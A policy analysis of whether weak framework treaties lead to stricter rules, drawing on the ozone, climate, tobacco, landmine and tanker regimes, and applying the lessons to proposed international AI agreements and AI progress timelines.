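- The researchers measured depth as the change in behaviour since each agreement was signed. On that measure, the fall in Russia's emissions after 1992, as its industry collapsed, would count as deep cooperation under the UNFCCC, and a treaty that halved the growth of emissions would score nothing.
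- Every agreement in the sample was in force. A strict treaty that never attracted enough ratifications would be missing, which makes the strict approach look safer than it is.
- Each agreement has a single depth score. The data show that most of the weak agreements had not become very deep by the late 1990s, but not whether they were deepening, or how fast.
- A treaty that starts with five members can easily quadruple, whereas one that starts with 150 cannot.

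Downs's examples from trade and European integration partly fill the gap about change over time. Under the original world trade agreement, the GATT, a government that lost a dispute could veto the ruling. When governments created the World Trade Organization in the 1990s, they agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers and gave up that veto. Downs thinks the negotiating history shows that they would not have accepted one without the other. Enforcement can also weaken again. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeal body, leaving it unable to hear new cases since December 2019. A losing government can therefore once more avoid a final ruling, now by appealing.

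For Downs, a strict treaty with few members is better only if it produces substantial benefits without the states that stay out, and he accepts that it often won't, for example on human rights or security. The data are therefore a reason to doubt that weak treaties reliably grow stronger, but they are too limited to show that most governments should have started with a small, strict treaty.

### The 2022 review of treaty evaluations

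Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published a much larger review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman says the team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. They used the 82 higher-quality studies for their main calculations.

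Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects governments intended. They found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Among these treaties, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design feature that seemed to help. Complaint, oversight and transparency procedures were not associated with better results. They conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance that lack enforcement are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort".

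The team's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed enforcement among the comparisons they would make, so they did not pick it out after seeing the results. The plan defined enforcement more broadly, though, counting "naming and shaming" alongside fines and legal penalties. It also listed several other comparisons, and the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely one is to look important by chance.

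Pooling such different studies creates bigger problems. To put child labour, trade flows and sulphur on one scale, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty (the standard error). Suppose one study finds that a trade agreement raised trade by 2%, with a standard error of 0.5 points, and another finds that an environmental treaty cut pollution by 20%, with a standard error of 10 points. The trade agreement's Z-statistic is 4 and the environmental treaty's is only 2, although the environmental treaty's effect is ten times as large. Trade economists can use records for thousands of pairs of countries, so their estimates tend to be precise, and trade treaties may look more effective partly because the data are better.

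Trade also differs from most other subjects in how states can penalize one another, so a penalty that works in trade may have no equivalent elsewhere. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that WTO members exchange concessions and can withdraw them from a member that cheats. Human rights involve no comparable exchange, because a government gains little when another treats its citizens well and can't usefully retaliate by mistreating its own.

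The review's finding about the size of negotiations is also hard to interpret. Treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have weaker effects, and those negotiated through bodies such as the WTO and the OECD did better than those from UN agencies. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that reaching consensus among many countries weakens the text. That is plausible, but the WTO and the OECD also deal largely with economic subjects, where treaties might do better however many countries negotiate them.

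Another result may favour framework conventions, depending on what explains it. Studies found the largest effects when they measured from the date of signing, much smaller ones from ratification, and none from entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think that the negotiation itself may change how governments behave. If so, an early, weak treaty could bring much of the benefit a treaty can offer. But governments might equally sign when they are already about to act, in which case the treaty would not have caused the change.

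Poirier's answer of "Not really" in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* is too strong. A study that finds no clear effect may be unable to detect one, as with several studies of Kyoto. Comparing members with non-members also works badly for the Montreal Protocol, because almost every country joined. The review is good evidence that a treaty without penalties often changes little on its own, but it assessed treaties separately, so it cannot show whether such treaties lead to better ones. If the Vienna Convention made the Montreal Protocol possible, for example, the benefit would appear under Montreal.

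Some specialists in health law are more hopeful about weak texts. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* cites research finding that various mechanisms have secured compliance even with "soft" international law. Its account of health reporting is less encouraging because countries largely assess themselves and few volunteer for outside evaluation.

### The entrenchment argument

Critics of framework conventions argue that weak treaties do little and also make strong ones less likely. They give four reasons. A weak treaty satisfies people who had been demanding action. The consensus rule lets opponents block anything stronger. Categories and routines from the early years outlast the reasons for them. And because the treaty exists, governments don't try other forums that might have worked better.

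Each of these also has to be compared with what would have happened without a convention. Saudi Arabia would have opposed limits on oil with or without a climate convention, so its opposition is evidence of entrenchment only if the convention made it more effective.

#### Public demand

The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov argued in 2020 that governments sometimes create "empty institutions" designed not to produce policy. They hide failed negotiations and give the public an impression of progress. One of his examples is the UN Forum on Forests. Governments failed to agree on a forest treaty at the Rio summit in 1992, set up the forum in 2000, and still have no treaty.

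Experiments lend this some support. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein reported that people became less supportive of a carbon tax when they could also choose a mild measure, signing households up for green electricity unless they opted out. The mild option seems to have given them hope of solving the problem cheaply.

The same experiments provide a good reply, because support for the tax recovered when the researchers told people how little the mild measure would achieve. Public demand may therefore survive a weak treaty if someone keeps publishing the gap between what countries promise and what is needed, as UNEP does for the climate. The largest climate protests so far took place in 2019, four years after the Paris Agreement, and many of the protesters cited its 1.5°C goal when criticizing their own governments. Dimitrov also counts the Copenhagen Accord as an empty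 institution, yet governments took much of it into the Paris Agreement. The forest example is the weakest part of the entrenchment argument, because Brazil and other countries with large forests opposed a treaty, so there might well be none today even without the forum.

#### Consensus and the missing voting rule

The climate convention required its first COP to adopt rules of procedure, including rules for making decisions. Draft rule 42, on voting, had two versions. One allowed a two-thirds vote on most matters of substance once efforts to reach consensus had failed. The other required consensus on all matters of substance except money. Oil exporters didn't want votes on emissions, and donor countries didn't want a majority made up of recipients to decide on finance. Under Article 7 of the convention, the COP has to adopt its rules by consensus, so a few countries could indefinitely block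 any rule that would allow others to outvote them.

Since 1995, the parties to the UN climate convention have provisionally applied the draft rules at every session, except the rule on voting. In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed amending the convention to allow a three-quarters vote as a last resort. The convention already permits a three-quarters vote on amendments, but the parties have never held one.

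Without a rule, objectors can sometimes block a decision but cannot count on doing so, because much depends on who chairs the meeting. Bell recounts that Angela Merkel, who presided in Berlin in 1995, declared the Berlin Mandate adopted despite Saudi objections, whereas a handful of objectors stopped the adoption of the Copenhagen Accord in 2009. Russia, Ukraine and Belarus were overruled at Doha in 2012 and then complained that consensus was "too vague".

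The best argument against voting is that it can't make an unwilling country cut its emissions. Bell thinks it can be sensible to overrule two countries that emit little, but unwise to overrule one whose action is essential, because it is unlikely to carry out what it opposed. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could vote, but as of 1996 they had decided everything by consensus. Even so, the possibility of a vote may well have made objectors more willing to compromise. Votes would also be useful for decisions that don't need every country's cooperation, such as guidance on the contents of an NDC.

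This premise is stronger than the others. Countries that refuse to join a small treaty can avoid acting themselves, but they can't stop its members from tightening their own rules. If the same countries join a framework convention that works by consensus, they can block stricter rules for everyone.

#### Old categories and vested routines

The climate annexes, which lasted from 1992 until the Paris Agreement, are the obvious example of categories that stayed in place after the reasons for them had gone. *Change in Global Environmental Politics* (2022) offers a general explanation. Changing an institution takes a great deal of political effort, and each government is willing to make that effort only if it expects others to do so at the same time. Until governments come to expect change at the same moment, old arrangements persist even as the reasons to change them build up.

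However, the book also finds that governments invest heavily in reform once they agree that the time for it has come. The climate talks fit this pattern fairly well. In Durban in 2011, governments set a 2015 deadline for a new agreement covering every country, and they met it. So the annexes delayed change without preventing it, though a delay of more than twenty years matters a lot when carbon dioxide is accumulating.

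Isak Stoddard and colleagues took a broader view of vested interests in a 2021 article on why three decades of climate policy had not reduced emissions. They found that carbon dioxide emissions were 60% higher than in 1990, and looked for causes in nine areas, including climate diplomacy, the fossil fuel industry, military power, finance and the economic models that governments rely on. They argued that power linked these areas, especially the power of groups that benefit from existing arrangements.

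Critics of the UNFCCC can cite this as proof of failure, but it somewhat weakens the entrenchment argument. Most of the causes that Stoddard and colleagues describe would have existed without the convention. If oil companies and energy-intensive economies could weaken the first treaty, they could probably have weakened or blocked a stricter one.

#### Rival forums

Some critics think the universal talks took effort that would have been better used in smaller groups. David Victor argued in *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011) that serious cooperation should begin among a few large emitters, who could make offers conditional on what the others did. Victor, who had earlier helped lead a project on how states carry out environmental treaties, described a history of "symbolic or opaque commitments without the intention to implement them fully" in a passage that The Environmental Forum quotes. George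 Shultz, the US secretary of state during the Montreal negotiations, similarly advised settling matters with the key countries before holding the big meeting.

*The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* praises the tobacco convention but lists the expense of treaty talks and the long wait for any benefit among the main disadvantages of treaties. Negotiations also take up diplomats' time, and those from small countries can attend only a limited number of meetings.

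The history of HFCs shows how one treaty can obstruct another. From 2009, several countries proposed controlling these gases under the Montreal Protocol, which had the experts, the fund and the procedures to do it. India, China and others argued that HFCs belonged under the climate treaties. Governments agreed to the controls only in 2016, in the Kigali Amendment. Disputes over cost and finance took up some of those seven years, but objectors could also cite the climate convention as a respectable reason to refuse.

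Even so, governments have often created new forums beside an existing treaty. *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance* (De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel, 2013) describes the spread of "regime complexes", loose sets of institutions in which public and private bodies work on the same subject without a single treaty in charge. On climate, Bell lists the G20, the Major Economies Forum, the Asia-Pacific Partnership and a group of about 30 countries working on soot and other short-lived pollutants. The climate convention evidently didn't prevent these. But they were all voluntary, and the Asia-Pacific Partnership closed in 2011, which suggests that large emitters were not waiting for a smaller forum to accept strict limits.

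Landmines are a better case for leaving a weak framework. The 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons has general rules and separate protocols, and its parties decide by consensus. In 1996 they agreed to restrict mines but not to ban them. That October, Canada invited any government that wanted a ban to negotiate one separately, and 122 countries signed the resulting treaty in December 1997. More than 160 eventually joined. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States never did, and in 2025 five European countries near Russia announced that they would leave. Downs took the mine ban to show that willing states need not wait for the rest. Going ahead without them was easier because a country that clears its own mines protects its own people, whoever else joins.

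### When tightening has followed

Framework conventions and other weak first treaties have led to stricter rules much more often under some conditions than under others. The tanker rules also began with a weak treaty, in 1954, so they belong in the comparison.

| Problem | Affordable ways to comply | Loss from staying outside | Main sources had real duties | Way to tighten without ratification | Result |
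|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Yes, within a few years | Yes, through trade | Yes, after a delay for developing countries | Yes, by vote | Repeated tightening |
| Oil from tankers | Yes | Yes, through access to ports | Yes | Yes, unless enough states object | Much stricter rules after two decades |
| Air pollution in Europe | For sulphur, less so for nitrogen | Little under the convention, though EU members also face EU law | Mostly | Rarely | Stricter limits in western Europe |
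| Tobacco | Yes | Little | Mostly | Only through guidelines | Firmer guidance, one protocol |
| Climate | Not until the 2010s | Very little | Not before 2015 | No | Slow and uneven |

Barrett (2024) emphasises the column on staying outside a treaty. MARPOL puts pressure on outsiders by letting ports turn away ships that don't meet its technical standards, and the Montreal Protocol does so through its trade ban, but climate pledges put no such pressure on them.

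Five cases can't show which of these conditions is necessary, especially since the ozone and tanker treaties had all of them. The conditions also influence one another. Governments are more willing to give up a veto when they expect the next cut to be cheap, so the chemists who found substitutes probably deserve part of the credit given to the Montreal Protocol's voting procedure. *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness* (Böhmelt, 2025) reports a link between how well institutions perform and their environmental results, but an easy problem could improve both.

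Chance events and threats also mattered. Governments tightened the tanker rules after large oil spills from the *Torrey Canyon* and other ships, and after the United States threatened in the 1970s to impose its own equipment standards on every tanker that used its ports. News of the Antarctic ozone hole likewise came soon after the Vienna Convention. An advantage of starting early is that a treaty already in place may help governments respond quickly to such shocks, though nobody can plan for them.

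### Evidence that would change the verdict

On present evidence, a weak start does not reliably lead to strict rules. It has led to them where compliance became affordable and, in the clearest cases, where those outside the treaty stood to lose something. There is less evidence that weak treaties themselves cause delay. That evidence is fairly good for consensus decision-making and the climate annexes, mixed for rival forums, and poor for public demand. Much of what looks like entrenchment is probably opposition that would have existed without the treaty.

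The case for weak starts would be much stronger if the parties to a framework convention accepted deep, binding duties on a problem with serious free riding, without trade penalties or EU law to enforce them. This has not happened in any of the five cases in the table. A strong round of NDCs in 2030 would also support the case, to a lesser extent, if it came from governments whose domestic politics had not changed, because the duty to submit a new plan would then be a more likely cause.

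The entrenchment argument would be stronger if negotiation records showed that governments had been ready to accept strict limits but settled for less because a framework was on offer. It would also be stronger if more groups of states left a stalled forum and quickly agreed on stricter rules, as they did over landmines. If the same group made no more progress outside the forum than inside it, the forum was probably not the obstacle.

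Repeating Downs's comparison with better data would also help. Researchers could measure each agreement's depth every few years against a modelled counterfactual. They would have to include treaties that never entered into force and negotiations that collapsed, because those failures are part of the risk of insisting on strict rules from the start.

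## AI agreements that exist and framework conventions proposed

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding treaty written specifically for AI, though it is not yet in force. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI, but neither can make rules. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under a 1980 arms treaty, and in November 2026 they agreed to start writing rules for these weapons. In 2024, two groups of researchers each proposed a broader agreement, a global framework convention on AI.

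### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states that works mainly on human rights and is separate from the European Union. Its Committee of Ministers adopted its framework convention on AI on 17 May 2024, and states began signing it in Vilnius that September. Eleven non-members, including the United States, Japan and Mexico, took part in the negotiations as observers, but China and India did not.

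The treaty text (Council of Europe, 2024) obliges each party to ensure that activities involving AI, from a system's design to its retirement, are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Most articles require parties to "adopt or maintain" measures on a subject, such as transparency, discrimination or personal data. A party whose laws already cover the subject may therefore not need new measures. The explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) confirms that the treaty is not intended to create new human rights obligations.

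Some duties are more specific. If a public agency uses an AI system to help decide who receives housing benefit, and the system could seriously affect people's rights, the state must have rules that give a rejected applicant enough information to contest the decision and somewhere to complain. Each party must also set up a process for assessing and reducing risks, including testing systems before their first use "where appropriate". It must consider whether to ban uses it finds incompatible with human rights, give an independent body the power to oversee compliance, and report to the conference of the parties (COP) within two years.

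Parties must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting for them. The rules for other companies are much looser. A party only has to "address" the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It declares whether it will apply the treaty's main duties to these companies or take "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a Dutch government record, reproduces three such declarations. Norway will apply the main duties to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures.

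The Council's own Parliamentary Assembly, PACE, had wanted a treaty that addressed everyone involved with AI. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, it regretted that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warns that the unclear wording makes the law less predictable, which matters because private companies play such a large part in AI. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links the treatment of public and private bodies to the treaty's origins in the Council of Europe. The unequal coverage also made the treaty easier to sign for the United States, whose negotiators had reportedly wanted to cover only public bodies.

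The treaty has three further exemptions:

- A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law. Ordinary policing remains covered, and so do the civilian uses of systems that also have security uses. But the treaty leaves each government to judge, at least at first, what its security requires.
- National defence is entirely outside the treaty, because the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes it.
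- Research on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a developer releases a system, its design and development should in principle comply as well.

The treaty had 21 signatories when Albania signed in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). They were the EU, 15 of the 19 Council members outside the EU, and Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. As of late October, only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council members. Because the EU is not a member, at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states. Even if all four came in December 2026, the treaty would not take effect until April 2027.

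### A framework mostly in name

The preamble to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI recognises the treaty's "framework character" and mentions that further instruments may supplement it. But unlike the Vienna Convention and the UNFCCC, the treaty has no article setting out how to adopt a protocol. Its Conference of the Parties can discuss additions and make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the text. The Committee of Ministers must approve any amendment and every party must then accept it, so a single party could block it. The Council of Europe intended this procedure for minor changes and expected major ones to come through "amending protocols".

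The parties to the AI convention could still write protocols, since states can always make another treaty. The Council's 2001 convention on cybercrime has gained two, on racist material online and on electronic evidence, although its text also says little about additions. The Council's 1995 framework convention on national minorities has never had a protocol. In that treaty, "framework" mainly means that each state decides how to apply general principles. The AI convention works in much the same way, so for now it is a framework convention mostly in name.

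The AI convention would also be an awkward starting point for a worldwide system. Villalobos and Maas note in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that states outside the negotiations can join only if they are invited with the consent of all the parties. They add that India stayed out of the cybercrime convention partly because it had no part in the negotiations. A party can leave the AI convention on little more than three months' notice, whereas a party to the Vienna Convention is bound for at least five years. The AI convention's COP must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, the same requirement that has left the climate talks without a voting rule.

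### The UN's scientific panel and dialogue

Governments promised both bodies in the non-binding Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the General Assembly settled the details in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years and do not represent their governments. Each year it summarises existing research in a report that should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that the panel can describe a risk but should not tell governments what to do about it. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegation objected that the panel went beyond the UN's proper role.

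The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The 2025 resolution scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The panel and the dialogue cover only civilian AI.

| Function | UN bodies in 2026 | A typical framework convention |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on facts | A panel summarises existing research | Parties must also do research and share data |
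| Regular meetings | A yearly dialogue, open to companies and campaigners | A COP, in which only the parties take decisions |
| National reports | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| New binding rules | No procedure | Protocols and amendments |

The UN has therefore created a good part of what a weak first treaty would provide, within about 18 months of the Compact. The climate science panel also existed before the climate treaty, and the AI panel could help prepare for a treaty in the same way. But the AI panel relies on what companies and governments choose to disclose. The European air convention's monitoring programme settled arguments about acid rain because governments supplied national emissions data. The nearest equivalent for AI would be developers' safety test results and records of serious incidents, which nobody has to give the panel. A treaty could require governments to collect and share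 them. The Council of Europe's convention goes a little way towards this by requiring its parties to exchange information about significant risks "as appropriate", including risks that arise in research and in companies.

### Autonomous weapons and the 1980 convention

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which governments adopted in October 1980, is a much clearer example of a framework with protocols. The convention itself bans no weapon, and each protocol deals with one kind. Governments wrote the convention together with its first three protocols, on undetectable fragments, mines and incendiary weapons, much as the negotiators of the UN tax convention now plan to do. A state must accept at least two protocols to join, so every party takes on some specific duties.

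The most admired protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons bans blinding lasers. In October 1995 the parties prohibited the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had used them widely. Few armies needed such weapons, and the ban doesn't cover the lasers they valued most, including those for measuring distance, guiding bombs or disabling an enemy's cameras, even if these sometimes injure someone's eyes.

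The parties did much less about landmines, which many armies considered essential. In 1996 they agreed that anti-personnel mines had to be detectable. Of those scattered by aircraft or artillery, at least 90% had to destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup mechanism had to ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still worked after 120 days. Governments could delay some of these requirements for nine years. States that wanted a complete ban wrote the 1997 treaty outside the convention, and another group did the same for cluster bombs in 2008.

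An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. The convention's parties decided in 2013 to discuss such weapons, and in 2019 they endorsed 11 non-binding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing international rules. According to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026), experts have two years to draft a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

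Autonomous weapons look more like landmines than like blinding lasers, whose ban campaigners often cite as a model. Armies already use drones that can steer themselves to a target after losing contact with the operator, and have strong reasons to keep them. It is also hard to verify whether a person approved a particular strike, because the same drone may work with or without approval depending on its software.

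Governments that want a ban could again negotiate elsewhere. In December 2024, 166 states voted in the General Assembly for further talks on autonomous weapons and three voted against, so there may be enough support to begin. But going ahead without the main military powers would be riskier than it was for landmines, because a country that gives up autonomous weapons may become more vulnerable to an enemy that has them.

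Villalobos and Maas cite the 1980 convention as an example of a framework bridging political divisions, and it did bring rival powers into one treaty during the Cold War. Its later record suggests that these powers could agree on strict rules much more easily for weapons they hardly needed than for weapons they relied on.

### A precedent in nanotechnology

Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester proposed a framework convention for nanotechnology, which uses materials engineered at a scale of billionths of a metre. Such materials can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance, and nobody knew which would be harmful. Governments could therefore have started by doing research and sharing information, then added rules as the risks became clearer.

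Governments never took up the proposal. They relied instead on the OECD, which began a joint programme on the safety of these materials in 2006 and in 2013 recommended that its members adapt their existing chemicals laws. No accident created wide demand for a treaty, and no large state campaigned for one. Much the same happened with proposals for a treaty on antimicrobial resistance, although that problem was already killing large numbers of people. Scientific uncertainty can justify a framework convention, but it seldom makes negotiating one urgent for governments.

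### Nine possible protocols

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, proposes a treaty to share the benefits of AI, reduce its global risks and give all countries a say in the main decisions. The convention would set out these aims and some principles and create a conference of the parties (COP). Negotiators might leave most other institutions to the protocols so that they could reach agreement quickly.

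The paper lists nine possible protocols:

- Three would deal with benefits: access to safe AI tools, the use of AI for global public goods such as vaccines, and the sharing of economic gains.
- Four would deal with risks: threats to public safety, concentration of power, manipulation of people's beliefs, and military uses.
- Two would deal with decisions: how to make them legitimately, and how to discuss longer-term questions such as whether AI systems could be sentient.

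States could join the protocols separately, and some subjects might fit better in other treaties. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would start with public safety, by which they mainly mean the use of AI as a weapon and the loss of human control over AI systems. They would start there because the harm could be catastrophic, it might come soon, and every state has an interest in avoiding it. The safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers by their risk to the whole world.

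| Global risk | Who could develop the system | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Anyone | National rules only |
| Manageable | Licensed developers | Common standards, such as independent safety tests and protection against theft of the model |
| Tolerable | A joint international laboratory | Authorisation, for shared global benefit |
| Unacceptable | Nobody | A ban until better safety methods reduce the risk |

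Five institutions would run the system. A council of governments would set the risk limits, and a scientific commission would estimate how dangerous particular AI systems are. An agency would write standards and check compliance. The laboratory would build the AI systems in the third tier, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest that existing bodies could take on some of these roles.

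As an example of a risk limit, the paper cites nuclear power, where a reactor's chance of severe core damage must typically be below one in 10,000 per year. With about 400 reactors worldwide, that would still allow one such accident every 25 years on average. A limit for AI would have to be far stricter if a single accident could harm people everywhere. It would also be much harder to apply, because engineers have decades of data on reactors, while the paper acknowledges that methods for estimating an AI system's risk are still in their infancy.

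Where scientists disagree, regulators would act on the most cautious reasonable estimate. If credible estimates of a system's yearly risk ran from one in a million to one in a thousand, regulators would use one in a thousand. This rule would give developers a reason to fund better evidence, but it would lead to arguments over whose estimates are credible, since one pessimistic expert could move a system into a higher tier.

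The council's power to change the limits resembles the power of adjustment in the Montreal Protocol, but it would work as quickly only if the council could outvote a member. Governments might accept such votes on licensing standards, but would find it much harder to accept a vote that took away their companies' best systems and gave the work to a joint laboratory.

The incentive to stay outside could be stronger than in the ten-state example, because an outsider could also take the technological lead that the members had given up. For a future in which AI advances quickly but control methods don't, the paper proposes denying outsiders the computing power they would need. This would put pressure on outsiders much as the Montreal Protocol's trade ban did. Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that ways to attract members and verify compliance still need a lot of work. They would let a core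 group of states start the safety protocol, but it would eventually have to cover every country.

### A hybrid convention

Villalobos and Maas, two researchers in law and AI governance, compare a framework convention with separate treaties on particular AI problems. They fear that separate treaties would divide the world. The United States and its allies might agree on fairly light rules for AI model safety, while China might lead developing countries that want stricter controls and a larger share of the benefits. A single convention could set general duties on both safety and benefit sharing and leave the details to protocols.

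Their other main argument is that protocols let governments wait for better evidence before setting detailed rules. A new technology's effects are hard to foresee, but by the time they are clear, the technology may be too widespread to control easily. A detailed treaty written too early could fix the wrong rules for decades, because treaties are hard to amend.

Villalobos and Maas doubt that it is safe for governments to begin with vague duties, because AI could cause harm sooner than climate change does, or harm that is harder to repair. They therefore recommend a hybrid convention, with firm duties where states already agree and protocols for the rest.

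| Usual weakness of a framework convention | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Vague first duties | Firm duties from the start, including bans on some kinds of AI |
| No early checks on compliance | Verification by an international body straight away, or at least a basic system that the COP could develop without a protocol |
| Long waits for protocols | A list of protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates |
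| Little loss from staying outside | Access to markets or to the benefits of AI only for states that comply |

The bans might cover highly advanced systems that can plan far ahead, that may pursue goals their developers did not intend, or that people could very easily misuse on a large scale. This is the most ambitious part of the proposal, and its premise that states agree is questionable. As evidence of agreement, Villalobos and Maas cite General Assembly resolutions calling for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and a growing view among governments and experts that some kinds or uses of AI should be illegal. But agreeing that AI should be safe is far from agreeing on which systems to ban. Governments had already tried most of the tobacco measures, but none has similar experience stopping its own companies from building their most capable models.

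Letting the COP develop verification without a protocol looks more practical, since the tobacco convention's COP has strengthened its guidelines in a similar way. If the treaty itself required parties to admit inspectors, the COP could probably improve inspection methods without new ratifications.

Fixed dates for protocols would make delay more visible, but a duty to negotiate does not oblige parties to agree. The Kyoto Protocol's parties, for example, began talks on new emissions limits on schedule but took seven years to agree.

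The economic incentives address the free-rider problem most directly. States could open their markets only to AI products from countries that meet common safety standards. They could also offer AI technology in return for compliance, as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty promises help with civilian nuclear power to states that give up nuclear weapons. Villalobos and Maas cite the 2022 review by Hoffman and colleagues as evidence that such incentives work, but the review's positive results are mainly from trade and finance, so the support is weaker than they suggest.

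Such incentives would probably work best on countries that import their AI. The United States and China have less to lose from exclusion because they have large domestic markets and develop most of the leading models. They are also the two countries whose companies a safety treaty most needs to cover.

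## Designing an AI agreement that tightens in time

If governments adopted a framework convention on AI in January 2027 and then worked at the pace of the Montreal Protocol, a binding protocol would enter into force in about October 2030. At the Kyoto Protocol's pace, it would enter into force in about October 2039, and at the pace of the protocol on illicit tobacco, in about May 2042. Its main duties would start later. These dates are based on the intervals, given earlier, between each convention's adoption and the entry into force of its first major protocol.

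| Pace | Protocol in force | First main deadline | What the original deadline was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal | October 2030 | April 2031 | Freezing the use of CFCs |
| Kyoto | October 2039 | September 2042 | Starting the first five-year emission limits |
| Illicit tobacco | May 2042 | May 2047 | Marking cigarette packets |

January 2027 is an optimistic starting point, because governments have not yet opened talks on a worldwide AI convention. Ratification can be faster than it was for these protocols, since the Paris Agreement took effect within 11 months. But even a protocol negotiated as fast as Montreal and ratified as fast as Paris would not take effect until mid-2030.

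Starting with a detailed treaty would not necessarily be quicker. If governments decided in January 2027 to negotiate one, and took as long as they did with the treaties on toxic chemicals and mercury, it would take effect between April 2034 and July 2035.

### Forecasts and measurements in late 2026

Some forecasters expect major change well before any of these dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

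Their main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes Claude, was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of this acceleration to AI's help with the research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

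Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR studied progress in automating AI research, which does not show that AI will soon be superhuman at everything else. He also thinks Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. Some accounts of the acceleration assume that AI makes each researcher seven times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that if this were true, a company would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI surveyed its researchers, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team to keep the newest models instead of an older one, which implies that they work only about 1.3 times as fast.

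Other sceptics doubt that benchmarks represent real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 33 times those OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times those Google measured. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to remain essential for the work between tasks, which nobody can specify precisely enough to hand over to AI. He and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

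Past errors are a reason to be cautious about forecasts of both fast and slow AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own *AI 2027* scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts, the public and people with strong forecasting records had all underestimated progress over the previous 18 months.

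Mowshowitz (2026) takes a position between these camps in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of AI taking over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half, and argues that a good plan has to work whether the crucial events come that year or later.

### If major change takes two years, five or fifteen

If major change comes by January 2029, no protocol negotiated at any of these speeds will be ready. Governments would have to rely on domestic law, whatever duties a first treaty contained, and emergency deals. They can make such deals when the subject is narrow. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, and it took effect a month later. A framework convention might help in such an emergency by providing contacts, shared data and draft texts.

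If the change comes in five years, in January 2032, only the Montreal pace is fast enough, and the first main deadline would fall nine months before the change. At the next fastest pace, that of the sulphur protocol, an AI protocol would arrive in late 2034. Montreal's pace depended partly on substitutes for CFCs, and nobody has a comparable substitute for the most capable AI models.

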